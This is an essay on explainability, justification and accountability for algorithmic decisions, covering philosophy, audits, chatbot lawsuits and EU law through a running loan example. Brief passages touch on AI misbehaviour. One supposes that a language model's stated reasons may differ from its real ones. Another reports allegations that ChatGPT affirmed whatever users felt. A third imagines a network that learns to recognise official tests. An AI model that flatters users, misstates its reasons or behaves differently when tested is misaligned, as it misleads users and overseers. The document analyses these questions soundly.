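Tom's queue is so lopsided that a reviewer can object to it without knowing anything about the model. But the coin-toss defence depends on how the system produced the list. The same 100 names in the same order might be defensible if the system had chosen them at random, but would be outrageous if it had used race.

Another of Babic and colleagues' examples counts against them more directly. They imagine an organ allocation algorithm that is simple and fair, except that it cuts a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car. They use it to show that understanding a system can destroy trust in it. But if an opaque network applied the same penalty, the overall pattern of transplants would still look fine, because few patients drive such cars and the effect is small. People would go on trusting a system they would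 reject if they knew its criteria, and their trust would be misplaced.

Babic and colleagues also discuss a rule of treating the sickest patients first in a flu outbreak, under which Black patients are four times as likely as White patients to be refused treatment. They say the cause of this disparity determines whether it discredits the rule. White patients may really be sicker, or the measure of sickness may miss illness in Black patients. Judging whether the rule is justified therefore requires a causal explanation, at least of the whole process.

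They could reply that none of this requires inspecting the model's internals. The hospital can change the recorded race in thousands of files and see whether anyone's place in the queue changes, and it can examine patients to find out whether the measure works. This reply seems right, and it brings their position close to Vaassen's, since the reviewer needs to know which factors make a difference. But changing an input and rerunning the model is also how one checks a counterfactual explanation, so post hoc methods do have a use in justification. The reviewer still has to think of the right factor, and few hospitals would think to test for one as unexpected as red sports cars.

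The comparison with courts has a weakness too. A trial judge who writes an opinion is defending their own decision. If a network sets the order of the queue, somebody at the hospital has to justify a decision they did not make. Babic and colleagues accept that evidence of a bribe would matter on appeal, however good the written reasons were. The actual reason for a decision also matters in cases of discrimination. If a lender's network refuses a woman because of her sex, and her debts would have justified refusal anyway, she may have no claim to the loan, but the lender has still wronged her.

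### Do AI systems have reasons of their own?

Babic and colleagues doubt that machines have motives to discover. They cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that explaining an agent's behaviour by its reasons means assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts rationally on them. They say that no such account can emerge from a mechanical post hoc explanation. Dennett's work is awkward support for their view, because the main example in his 1971 paper on the subject was a chess-playing computer, whose moves people can often predict best by treating it as if it wanted to win.

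Schmidt, Baum and colleagues, who argue that AI systems can have reasons, would also disagree. On their view, it makes sense to ask what a hiring system took to count against April, the candidate it left out of its top three. A manager could use the answer to judge the decision by comparing it with the considerations that ought to count.

It is hard to accept that the lender's formula, which only multiplies and adds, has motivating reasons. The idea is more plausible for a large language model that reads the whole file, weighs one fact against another and changes its assessment when somebody points out a mistake. But if such a model does have motivating reasons, they may not be the ones it writes down.

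A reviewer doesn't have to settle this dispute to find out whether a woman's sex affected the decision to refuse her. The reviewer only needs to ask what caused the decision, and even a decision made by a formula has causes.

### Which decisions call for an explanation

Robbins thinks the guidelines should demand explanations for particular decisions rather than require AI itself to be explicable. If his daughter hits her brother, he expects her to explain herself, but if she suddenly starts dancing, "I don't know" is a perfectly good answer. Whether she owes an explanation depends on what she did, so it would be silly to conclude that children must be explicable. In the same way, a decision needs an explanation when it can harm someone, whether a person or a machine makes it.

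A principle that all AI must be explicable would therefore rule out useful systems for no good reason. One of Robbins's examples is software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was 93% accurate, compared with 73% for human operators, and about 30 seconds faster. Robbins argues that it can't do harm, because a caller whose cardiac arrest it misses is no worse off than before. But he mentions in a footnote that operators might come to rely on it and miss cases they would once have caught. If so, the software is harmless only as long as people use it carefully, and its accuracy alone would not show whether they do.

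Refusing a loan does require an explanation, but Robbins argues that anyone able to judge the explanation could have programmed the acceptable considerations directly. He concludes that opaque machine learning should not make such decisions. Babic and colleagues reply that people can know which considerations are acceptable without knowing how much each should count. A law school might agree to consider only grades and admission test scores, and use machine learning to find the best combination. The lender could likewise choose income, job tenure and debt as its criteria, and use machine learning on ten years of repayment records to set the weights.

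The reply works for a model like the lender's formula, but an interpretable model is often adequate when there is only a short list of approved inputs. The reply is much weaker for a network that forms its own combinations of hundreds of inputs, because nobody has approved those combinations.

Babic and colleagues present justifiability as a way to follow Robbins's recommendation, because it concerns the decision and not the decision-maker. But Robbins asks for something they don't offer, which is the considerations that actually contributed to the decision. Suppose an algorithm labels a man a dangerous criminal because of his race, and he does turn out to be dangerous. A reviewer who looked only at the result would find the label justified, but the next man the algorithm labels for the same reason may be harmless.

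### Explanations that nobody can check

Robbins later became more sceptical about the explanations themselves. In *When is Explainable AI Useful?* (2025), he separates outputs that people can verify from outputs that they can't. If software classifies a mole as cancerous, a biopsy will show whether it is right, so an explanation adds nothing of ethical value. No such test can show that a candidate was the best one for a job. People need to know the considerations behind that kind of output, but Robbins argues that post hoc methods can't reliably supply them. He compares these methods to a translator working from a language that nobody else can read. Using one to explain a hiring system is like asking an outside panel to guess why a committee chose someone, without speaking to the committee.

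Robbins concludes that such explanations have scientific value at most. For example, if a network relies on an unexpected feature of moles, researchers can test whether that feature is connected with cancer.

His mole example is less clear-cut than it looks, because doctors take a biopsy when the software reports cancer, but a patient whose mole it classifies as harmless may go home without one. An explanation showing that the software had relied on a pen mark beside the mole could prompt a doctor to look again. The comparison with translation is fair for LIME and SHAP when they are applied to a large network, but not for counterfactuals, which people can check against the model.

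Christian Herzog's *On the Ethical and Epistemological Utility of Explicable AI in Medicine* (2022) had already defended explicability in medicine and opposed the attitude that whatever heals is right. Herzog argued that explicable systems support the contact between doctor and patient and, in the longer term, help medical science learn from practice. The second point makes it hard to separate scientific from ethical value as sharply as Robbins does, because patients benefit if an unexpected feature leads to earlier diagnoses. However, this benefits future patients without giving the current patient or doctor more control over the diagnosis, and Robbins is mainly concerned with that kind of control.

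### Writing a justified refusal

*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) applies the idea of justifiability to credit scoring. Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how someone arrived at a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is how they defend it. Judges aren't expected to report which of their neurons fired when they reached a judgment, but Górski argues that XAI methods offer consumers something similar. He argues that sending consumers weights and scores creates a "regulatory fiction", in which the lender formally complies with the rules but the applicant learns nothing useful. Lawyers in his earlier research were unsure what to make of texts that highlighted the passages most relevant to an AI system's classification.

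Górski thinks the lender should set out the facts, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and an argument that leads from them to the refusal. A Polish court that consults an expert can't just say that the expert has decided. Górski expects the same of a bank that buys scores from an agency, especially since the EU's Court of Justice has ruled that a score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Such a letter would have to state the recorded debt, so the refused applicant could spot the mistake.

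Górski suggests that large language models could write these justifications from the case file and the output of XAI tools, with a layer of logical rules to help prevent invented facts. This is the riskiest part of his proposal, because a system that is good at finding respectable reasons can find them for almost any refusal, including one that a network made because of a proxy for the applicant's sex. Babic and colleagues warn against justifications meant only to placate people, and doubt that anyone should automate them.

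A lender can guard against this by checking the reason in each letter against the model. If the letter cites the debt of €10,000, the lender can lower the debt to €8,000, run the formula again and see the score reach 30. If the letter cites a lack of savings, adding savings will leave the score at 28, because the formula doesn't use them.

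## Whether accountability needs an explainable model

Porter, Zimmermann and colleagues (2022), in *Distinguishing two features of accountability for AI technologies*, separate giving an explanation from facing consequences. For example, a lender can check every reason in its refusal letters against its model and still face no consequences when a refusal turns out to be wrong. Bovens's definition of accountability includes both features, but Porter and colleagues think that people in AI ethics often emphasise explanation and leave its link to consequences vague.

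### Explaining and being held responsible

The consequences can be moral, such as blame or a demand for an apology, or legal, such as an order to pay compensation. The account a forum needs before it imposes a consequence depends on which consequence it is considering, so Porter and colleagues distinguish three kinds of account. Their example is a system that advises doctors on diabetes.

| Kind of account | In the hospital | At the lender |
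|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | The system recommended insulin | The formula gave 28 points and the lender refused |
| Causal | The insulin lowered the patient's glucose | The recorded debt of €10,000 kept the score below 30 |
| Normative | Insulin was right because simpler treatments had failed | People with these finances too rarely repay |

XAI methods help with descriptions and can approximate the causes of an output, but the normative account, or justification, has to come from the people who built the model or chose to use it.

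Porter and colleagues give three reasons for distinguishing explaining from facing consequences. First, more people owe explanations than bear consequences. An engineer may have to give evidence in court about an accident for which only the employer is liable. Second, people use certain techniques to explain machines, which don't explain anything themselves, so somebody still has to settle who owes an explanation to whom. Third, different kinds of responsibility call for different kinds of explanation. Moral blame depends mainly on a normative explanation, which gives the reasons that justify what people did. If engineers had good reasons for adding automatic emergency braking to a car and did the work diligently, it would be unfair to blame them for a rare injury. Courts can often decide who is liable from a description of what happened and a causal link.

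Porter and colleagues also write that an explanation of how an AI system led to a bad outcome is often necessary for deciding whom to hold responsible, though never enough. That explanation need not describe the model's inner workings. "The clerk typed the wrong debt" would explain how the lender's system led to a wrongful refusal even if the system were a neural network that nobody understood.

### Procedures that outsiders can verify

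*Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by Joshua Kroll and colleagues, proposed a way to check a decision without seeing the rule behind it. Williams, Cloete and colleagues (2022), in *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*, quote its view that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. Disclosure may be unnecessary because outsiders have other ways to study a program, and insufficient because the code may be too hard to analyse.

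The proposal relies on two tools from cryptography. Before taking any applications, the lender publishes a commitment to its formula and threshold, which keeps them hidden but prevents the lender from secretly changing them. With each refusal, the lender then supplies a zero-knowledge proof. This shows the applicant that the committed formula and threshold give this result for the recorded figures, without revealing either one. In principle this works for a neural network too, although the proofs take a lot of computation for large models.

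A manager could not raise the threshold from 27 to 30 in March without publishing a new commitment, so applicants would at least learn that something had changed. Nor could a loan officer quietly approve a friend. But the proof shows only that the lender followed its own rule. It would be just as valid if the rule penalised carers, or if the lender used a debt figure of €10,000 for an applicant who owes €8,000.

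Reviewability, the approach of Cobbe and colleagues, covers more of what can go wrong. They take it from English administrative law, in which judges reviewing a public body's decision look at a process that begins before the decision and extends to its effects. Applied to the lender, this means keeping records at four points:

- **Commissioning.** Why did the lender want the system, and who approved it?
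- **Building.** Where did the repayment data come from, and how did the developers test the model?
- **Deciding.** Which figures did the system use for this applicant, and what did the loan officer do with the score?
- **Investigating.** Who has complained, and what did the lender change?

Cobbe and colleagues want to extend the habit of looking at the whole process to private companies, but not the legal standards for public bodies. The records would show the wrong debt and the manager's decision about the threshold. But if the lender used a neural network, the records would not show why it scored one applicant below another.

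### Judging a system by its results

Auditors can also examine how a system has treated people without examining how it works. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms and blogs as mathbabe, defends this approach in *black box auditing is fine* (2024). Critics had argued that auditors without inside access have to guess which inputs might produce strange behaviour. O'Neil answers that she uses all the historical data she can get, so she sees what happened to actual people. She calls "understanding" a misleading and unattainable goal, because even the programmers don't have it.

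Results can be good evidence of harm. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 151 independent audits in which roughly 8–10% of algorithmic recommendations were potentially harmful. But historical data provide little evidence about kinds of applicants the lender has not yet seen, or about a model it adopted last week. O'Neil's method also requires data that a company may hand over only when a regulator insists.

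### Is opacity the wrong target?

In *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, Johnson (2022) argues that the debate pays too much attention to opaque algorithms and too little to the people around them. On this view, accountability is a social practice that needs actors, forums, sanctions, and shared beliefs about who owes an explanation for what. When Volkswagen's emissions fraud came to light, regulators, customers and the company all agreed that Volkswagen had to explain what it had done. No comparable agreement exists about algorithms, and making a model transparent would not create one.

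Johnson allows that accountability can exist where people disagree about it. If residents demand to know what a factory releases into their water and the factory replies that no law requires it to tell them, their demand may help establish a norm that it should. A policy statement by the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, already contains a similar norm for algorithms. It holds institutions responsible for the decisions of the algorithms they use, even if they cannot explain the results in detail, but only encourages them to produce explanations.

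The Volkswagen case also supports Johnson, because outside researchers exposed the high emissions by measuring exhaust on the road, not by reading the software. The software did matter for deciding who was to blame, because engineers had written instructions to recognise an official test. If an opaque network had learned to do this by itself, the company would still have owed an explanation, but blame would have been harder to establish because the company could have denied much more convincingly that it intended to cheat.

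### Who is to blame and who has to pay

*(How) Does Accountability Require Understanding ML Models?*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, builds on this difference. It says that worries about accountability mix several issues, and it focuses on who is to blame when an AI system causes harm and who has to compensate the victim. It argues that these two questions require different information and that neither answer entails the other.

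In the lender's case, if the clerk typed carelessly, the clerk is to blame but the employer may have to pay. If everyone was careful and the error still went unnoticed, nobody is to blame, but the law could still require compensation. If a manager abolished the file checks but a colleague caught every mistake in time, the manager deserves blame but owes nobody money.

Blame depends on what people knew, intended and could have done. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), an experiment with mock jurors, used four factors for each party: whether it contributed to the harm, did so intentionally, had an obligation to prevent the harm, and could have prevented it with reasonable effort. A model's opacity matters mostly for the last factor, because people may be unable to prevent what they cannot detect.

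Compensation requires evidence of the harm, its cause and its cost, as well as a rule for who pays. Under a fault-based rule, the victim also has to show that someone was careless. Strict liability removes that requirement. Porter and colleagues point out that a defendant under strict liability does not have to justify its conduct, because the only issue is whether it stands in the relevant relation to the harm. For example, an employer can be liable for an employee's wrong without having done anything wrong itself. Cooper and colleagues warn that victims bear the cost of harms from AI when it is unclear who is accountable.

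Suppose a law made lenders compensate anyone they refused because of a wrong figure. The applicant would have to prove that the debt was €8,000 and that the lender would have approved the loan if it had used that figure. Running the model again with the right figure would settle the second point, and this works for a neural network as well as for a formula.

Strict liability shows that consequences can be imposed without an explanation of fault, but not that accountability as a whole can do without explanations, because a lender that silently paid every claim would never have to account for its conduct. It might treat the payments as a cost of doing business and leave the files unchanged.

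### What US courts have asked for in chatbot cases

Lawsuits over chatbots are testing these distinctions. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her son's suicide, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. The company argued that its chatbot was a service and that users had a right to receive its speech. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the court treated the chatbot as a product for these claims because they concerned specific design features. The court was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

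In February 2026, a California judge brought together twelve suits against OpenAI (Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). The plaintiffs who asked for this alleged that the company had released ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing, safeguards or warnings. They objected to particular features, including its humanlike mannerisms, its tendency to affirm whatever the user feels and a memory that stores intimate details.

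Plaintiffs often rely on strict liability and negligence at once. The *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges a defective design and a failure to warn under both. Strict product liability still requires a defect, but people can sometimes recognise one without knowing how the product works internally. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes one of the California cases, in which the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine argue that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect.

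OpenAI's defences also focus more on what happened and what the company could have known than on the inside of the model. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI told the Raines that the full chat history showed ChatGPT had not caused Adam's death. The company said that he had described having suicidal thoughts years before he used ChatGPT, and that it had told him more than 100 times to seek help. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the company argued that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn.

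Both sides therefore need the conversations. In December 2026, a judge in California ordered the release of ChatGPT's conversations with the person who carried out the February school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that victims, their families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) reports that the company had tried to keep the records confidential, and that the judge also had most of the redactions removed.

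The eight state attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 rely on another kind of evidence. Their main charge, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that the company made unfounded claims of safety. To prove that, the states have to compare what OpenAI told the public with what it knew, and they point to whistleblowers and safety testing they consider insufficient.

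So far the arguments have been about design choices, tests, warnings, internal knowledge and chat records. Plaintiffs have not had to explain why the model produced a particular sentence to bring a claim. But these are allegations, defences and early rulings. Plaintiffs who go to trial also have to prove that the design caused the harm, and the model's opacity may matter more at that stage.

### When the model itself matters

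Lawyers often try to prove that a design was defective by showing that a safer one was feasible. The National Law Review article suggests that this may not suit generative AI, because no particular piece of programming produces a particular answer. This is less of a problem for safeguards outside the model. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* mentions automatic disengagement during a crisis, which plaintiffs say companies could have used. An expert could replay a conversation with such a safeguard on and see where the safeguard stops it, without knowing anything about the model's weights.

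It is harder to prove that the company trained the model badly. If plaintiffs claim that one round of training made a chatbot flatter its users, they have to show how it would have behaved without that round. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) proposes ways to estimate this for each stage of a model's development. Such estimates matter most when different companies are responsible for different stages. A lender that adapts another company's language model will want to know whether a bias came from the original training or from its own adjustments, since that may decide who pays.

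Hilbert is optimistic that courts can trace responsibility through these stages, because people always choose a machine-learning system's goal, its training data and where to use it. This is a good reply to the claim that no human was involved, but it doesn't show that any of those people were at fault. A network trained to predict who will repay may penalise women, even though the goal itself is innocent. Hilbert accepts that people are less responsible for what they could not foresee, and lists the difficulty of proving fault inside an opaque model as one of four gaps that the law still has to close.

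When several AI agents and people work together, investigators first have to find the component that failed. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, cite a benchmark on which the best methods of a common type, which have a model read the logs and name a culprit, identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2% of the time. In their own system, each agent signs its messages and states which earlier messages it is acting on. After an accident, the system reruns the events with suspected causes removed. It then gives each participant a degree of responsibility, which in simple cases is

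1 / (k + 1)

where k is the number of other things that would have had to be different before this participant's action could make the difference.

In the loan example, correcting the debt alone would have raised the score to 30, which was enough for approval. Keeping the old threshold of 27 would also have been enough on its own. The clerk and the manager therefore each get 1 / (0 + 1) = 1. If the clerk and the credit agency had each made an error that was enough on its own for a refusal, each would get ½. The degrees measure causal involvement and need not add up to 1. The system finds someone culpable only if they also breached a duty, so it would clear a manager who was entitled to raise the threshold.

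Du and Chen say that their system audits the event, not the model. It needs complete records and components that investigators can rerun exactly, and when another company hosts the models, it can provide only statistical evidence. The system can establish that a planning model gave a wrong instruction and that the accident would not have happened without it, but not why the model gave that instruction. The model's developer has to find that out to prevent another accident. Similarly, a forum that wants the lender to repair a network, and not just pay for its mistakes, needs to know why the network made them.

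Discrimination is perhaps the strongest reason to examine a model's internals. Suppose the lender approves 600 of 1,000 men and 600 of 1,000 women. Its network could still have refused 50 women over career breaks that it does not count against men, and approved 50 other women whom it would have refused as men. An auditor who compared only the totals would miss this. Comparing men and women with career breaks could reveal it, but the auditor would have to think of doing so. Approval rates are also weak evidence of bias when a group is small. If the lender approved only 8 of 20 applicants from a religious minority, compared with 60% of everyone else, chance alone would produce a result that low about 6% of the time. Examining what the network represents, for example whether it has inferred an applicant's sex or religion, can help auditors decide which characteristic to vary in their tests.

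However, in one of the best-known cases of algorithmic bias, inspecting the model would not have revealed the main problem. A US healthcare algorithm of a type that affects about 200 million people a year gave Black patients less access to extra care than White patients who were no sicker. Hilbert traces this to the designers' decision to predict past healthcare costs instead of health needs. An accurate explanation of how the algorithm predicted costs could have failed to reveal that costs were the wrong thing to predict. *Beyond Model Interpretability* (2024) argues that such a case also needs a "socio-structural" explanation of how society shaped the model's outputs. Here that would include why hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients with the same needs.

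Accountability in general therefore does not need an explainable model, but some findings are very hard to reach without one. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) objects that people can't recognise a power as rightful if they can't see the logic by which it governs them, however accurate it is. Better evidence would not remove this objection. Where nobody can explain individual decisions, Abiri would instead accept published principles for the whole system, short letters giving reasons, and a predictable way to get a decision reviewed. The letters would be honest only if they gave the reasons of a person who had reviewed the case, so the review should come before the letter.

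### An explanation that nobody has to act on

An explainable model may not be sufficient for accountability. The best refusal letter the lender could write would contain the formula, the applicant's figures, the contributions of −4, −4 and −2, and a statement that €2,000 less debt would have led to approval. The applicant would see that the recorded €10,000 is wrong and write back. But if the lender had no complaints office and no regulator was interested, nothing further would happen.

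Suppose there is also a complaints office, but it has no right to see the files. It forwards the letter, and the lender sends the same explanation again. If the office can demand the files, it discovers the mistake, but the lender can still keep the refusal in place if the office's findings aren't binding. The applicant has a good chance of getting the loan only if somebody can order a correction or impose consequences for refusing one, even though the explanation is equally good in every case.

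A forum with real power may still achieve little if few people use it. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) discusses a 2023 class action against the insurer UnitedHealth. Families alleged that the company's nH Predict algorithm had denied care that doctors had approved, and that the company kept using it despite a known error rate of 90% because it expected fewer than 1% of patients to appeal. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says the tool was a guide and did not make coverage decisions. If the allegations are true, the right to appeal gave the company little reason to fix the tool, even if appeals usually succeeded.

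Pamuk makes a related point about governments in *Beyond Transparency*, arguing that counterfactual explanations and transparency promise to empower citizens but leave them dependent on experts and officials. If a lender tells a refused applicant that €2,500 more income would have been enough, the applicant learns how to meet the lender's criteria but gains no say over them. Williams and colleagues add that a duty to be transparent has little effect unless someone can hold an organisation to account for breaching it.

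Explanations can even help an organisation avoid consequences. Porter and colleagues worry that when someone asks whether a decision was right, people will hide behind the data that XAI methods produce. But explanations sometimes help create a forum. If the lender's published formula took points off carers, newspapers might report it and customers might leave. According to Johnson, new practices of accountability often begin this way, though the pressure comes from the people who respond, not from the formula itself.

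### What evidence each question needs

*Transparency as Answerability* (2026) suggests starting from the question someone asks about a system, because each question requires different information. The system's design determines whether that information exists.

| Question | Evidence at the lender | Is an explanation of the model needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to answer for the refusal? | Contracts, job descriptions, the name of a manager | No |
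| Did the lender follow its own rule? | A commitment made in advance, with a proof for each decision | No |
| Were the facts right? | The file and the applicant's documents | No |
| Did an error change the result? | A rerun with the correct figure | No, but someone must be able to run the model |
| Who is to blame? | What each person knew, intended, had to do and could have prevented | Sometimes, to show whether anyone could have detected the fault |
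| Who has to pay? | The harm, its cause and a rule that assigns the cost | Sometimes, to prove a defect or a cause |
| Which component failed? | Signed records, and reruns with one component changed | Often, if the fault arose in training |
| Did the model discriminate? | Results by group, and tests that change one characteristic | Often, if the proxy is unknown or the group is small |
| Was the refusal right? | Reasons that people are prepared to defend | It can help, but cannot settle the matter |
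| What happens if the answer is bad? | The forum's power to order a correction or impose a cost | No |

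## What the law requires to be explained, and by whom

In the European Union, a refused applicant can sometimes go to court to get an explanation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Lawyers argued for years about whether this meant an explanation of the particular decision or only a general description of the system. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on this question in February 2025, in a case about a mobile phone contract.

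### CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile operator refused a contract to a customer, identified as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency had told CK, among other things, that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it argued in court that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more. It lost in 2019 and the decision became final. The agency still told CK nothing new, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, concluded that the agency had already done enough.

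CK challenged the city in a Vienna court, which asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the disclosed information. CK had good reason to check, because the information the agency had sent her showed a very good credit standing, yet the assessment behind the refusal treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

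The CJEU ruled that CK can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The main purpose is to let her give her point of view and contest the decision, which she can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it. The explanation therefore has to be concise and intelligible, and neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The agency must explain the calculation even if it is complicated.

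The words "actually applied" require a faithful explanation, so one that is merely plausible would not be enough. The CJEU also held that if the assessment behind the refusal differed from the result the agency reported to CK, the agency must explain the difference.

The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court could accept, as one way to meet the standard, a statement of how far different data about CK would have changed the result. This resembles the counterfactual explanations Wachter and colleagues proposed. But the person must also be able to understand which of their data the system used, and "with €42,500 you would have been approved" covers only income. To be safe, the lender in the running example should also say that it considered debt and time in the job, and how much each would have had to change. It could probably send its formula too, with a worked example, since the CJEU objected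 to complex formulas and this one has only three inputs.

The wrong debt figure comes under a different right. The CJEU pointed out that people can check whether their data are correct through the general right of access, which is in the same article of the GDPR but applies even without an automated decision. If the applicant asks, the lender must therefore disclose the €10,000 it recorded, even if its explanation of the model leaves that figure out. The applicant can then have the mistake corrected.

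### Trade secrets

A company that considers the information a trade secret has to give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law had excluded access, as a rule, whenever access would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that this was incompatible with the GDPR, which requires the interests to be weighed case by case.

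This takes the decision about secrecy away from the party that benefits from it. However, the CJEU did not adopt the expert's list, so CK may receive an explanation that she cannot check. She would then depend on an authority or a court to compare it with the agency's real procedure. Data protection authorities have the power to do this, since the GDPR lets them demand all the information they need for their work, but they may not use that power. CK had won in 2019, and more than five years later she was still trying to get the decision enforced.

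### When a score is a decision

The operator turned CK down, but the credit agency owes her the explanation because of an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA had argued that it only supplied scores and that the banks made the decisions. In December 2023 the CJEU ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

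The CJEU was worried that people would otherwise get no explanation. The agency would have no duty to give one, because it had not made a decision, and the bank would be unable to, because it generally doesn't know how the agency arrives at its scores. The ruling puts the duty on the agency, which has that knowledge.

This part of the GDPR, though, covers only decisions based solely on automated processing that affect someone significantly. If a loan officer reads the whole file and treats the score as one factor among several, then perhaps neither the agency nor the lender owes the applicant an explanation of the score's logic. An employer who followed Baum and colleagues' advice and let a human such as Herbert genuinely make the final decision could therefore have no duty under the GDPR to explain the system to the candidate. Two newer laws reduce this problem because they also apply when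 a human decides with a machine's help.

### Three duties to explain

The newer laws are the Consumer Credit Directive (EU) 2023/2225, which covers most consumer loans, and the EU's AI Act.

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the explanation | The organisation that makes the automated decision, which can be a credit agency | The lender | The deployer of the AI system |
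| To whom | The person the decision significantly affects | A consumer whose creditworthiness the lender assessed with automated processing of personal data | A person who considers that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights |
| Of what | The logic involved, and the significance and expected consequences for the person | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision | The role of the AI system in the procedure, and the main elements of the decision |
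| From when | 25 May 2018 | 20 November 2026 | 2 August 2026, but the classification it relies on applies only from 2 December 2027 |

The credit directive fits the refused applicant's case best. It gives consumers a right to human intervention by the lender, which includes an explanation, a chance to state their view, and a review of both the assessment and the decision. An applicant who notices the wrong debt in the explanation can ask the same lender to review the decision. Because the directive works through national laws, the details vary by country, and applicants must wait for these rights if their country is late in passing its law.

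It is not certain when the AI Act's right to an explanation starts to apply. The right, in Article 86, covers decisions that rely on high-risk systems listed in an annex to the Act, including systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Most of the Act's rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days before that date, the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the timetable in Article 113. The main chapter on high-risk systems now applies to the listed systems only from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* that the amendments leave other dates unchanged, so the right appears to have applied since August 2026. But the rule that classifies the listed systems as high-risk is in the postponed chapter. A lender could therefore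 argue that no credit-scoring system is legally high-risk yet, and that nobody can invoke Article 86 against it before December 2027. An applicant could reply that the legislators could easily have postponed the right as well but chose not to.

This may matter little in credit cases, because Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. It matters more to someone like April, who has no equivalent of the credit directive to rely on if a manager rejects her with the help of a ranking system.

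The AI Act is also narrower than the other two laws in that it does not cover programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people. If a consultant chose the lender's three weights by hand, the formula may not count as AI, though the GDPR and the credit directive would still apply. The most transparent model would then fall outside the AI Act's duty to explain, even though the applicant might have just as many questions about the refusal.

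### A decision has more parts than a model

All three laws place the duty on an organisation, so a lender can't meet it by saying that its software is explainable. They also require an explanation of a decision or an assessment, while XAI methods describe a model. At the lender, the "main elements of the decision" would presumably include the threshold of 30 and whether a loan officer looked at the file or just forwarded the result, neither of which SHAP would report.

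*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) is an attempt to connect the law to XAI methods through the properties of explanations, on the ground that the law requires certain properties and the methods supply them. A legal expert on the team grouped the AI Act's provisions into requirements, using criteria such as who receives the explanation and whether it concerns an individual output. The team then recorded whether each requirement makes faithfulness, robustness and low complexity mandatory, desirable or neither, and used the results to rank methods by their potential for compliance.

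A ranking like this would help an engineer choose between LIME and SHAP, but a high rank can't establish that a lender complies with the law, because the model is only part of the decision.

*The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) used a questionnaire and interviews to find out what legal experts expect from XAI under the GDPR, with credit as the test case. The experts found the explanations they were shown hard to understand and lacking in information. The study also raises the problem that the organisation giving an explanation and the person receiving it have different interests. A lender can usually choose among several correct explanations, and it has little reason to choose the one that makes the refusal easiest to contest. The CJEU's ruling, which came out around the same time as the study, gives applicants a better basis for objecting to such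 a choice, because an explanation that doesn't help them contest the decision fails in its main purpose.

### When the supplier has the evidence

SCHUFA calculated its own scores, so the CJEU could require an explanation from the company that knew how they were produced. This approach works less well when a lender rents software and runs it for its own purposes, because the supplier then usually processes the data on the lender's behalf, and the GDPR leaves the duty to explain with the lender.

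Jankov and Piernot (2026), in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, argue that EU law is getting clearer about which organisation has to explain a decision, but that this organisation often lacks the evidence to do so. Companies commonly log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but often not the model version, the instructions it was given, the documents it retrieved or the thresholds applied afterwards. This information may be split among several suppliers, who can update a hosted model at any time.

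Suppose the lender sends its applications to a language model hosted by another company. The model rejects an applicant in March, the supplier replaces the model in May, and the applicant asks for an explanation in June. The lender still has the application and the score, so it can change the income, run the new model and produce a counterfactual. But the new model did not make the March decision, so the result would not reliably explain the procedure "actually applied" to the applicant. The lender would owe an explanation it could no longer give, and better XAI methods would not help unless somebody had kept the old model.

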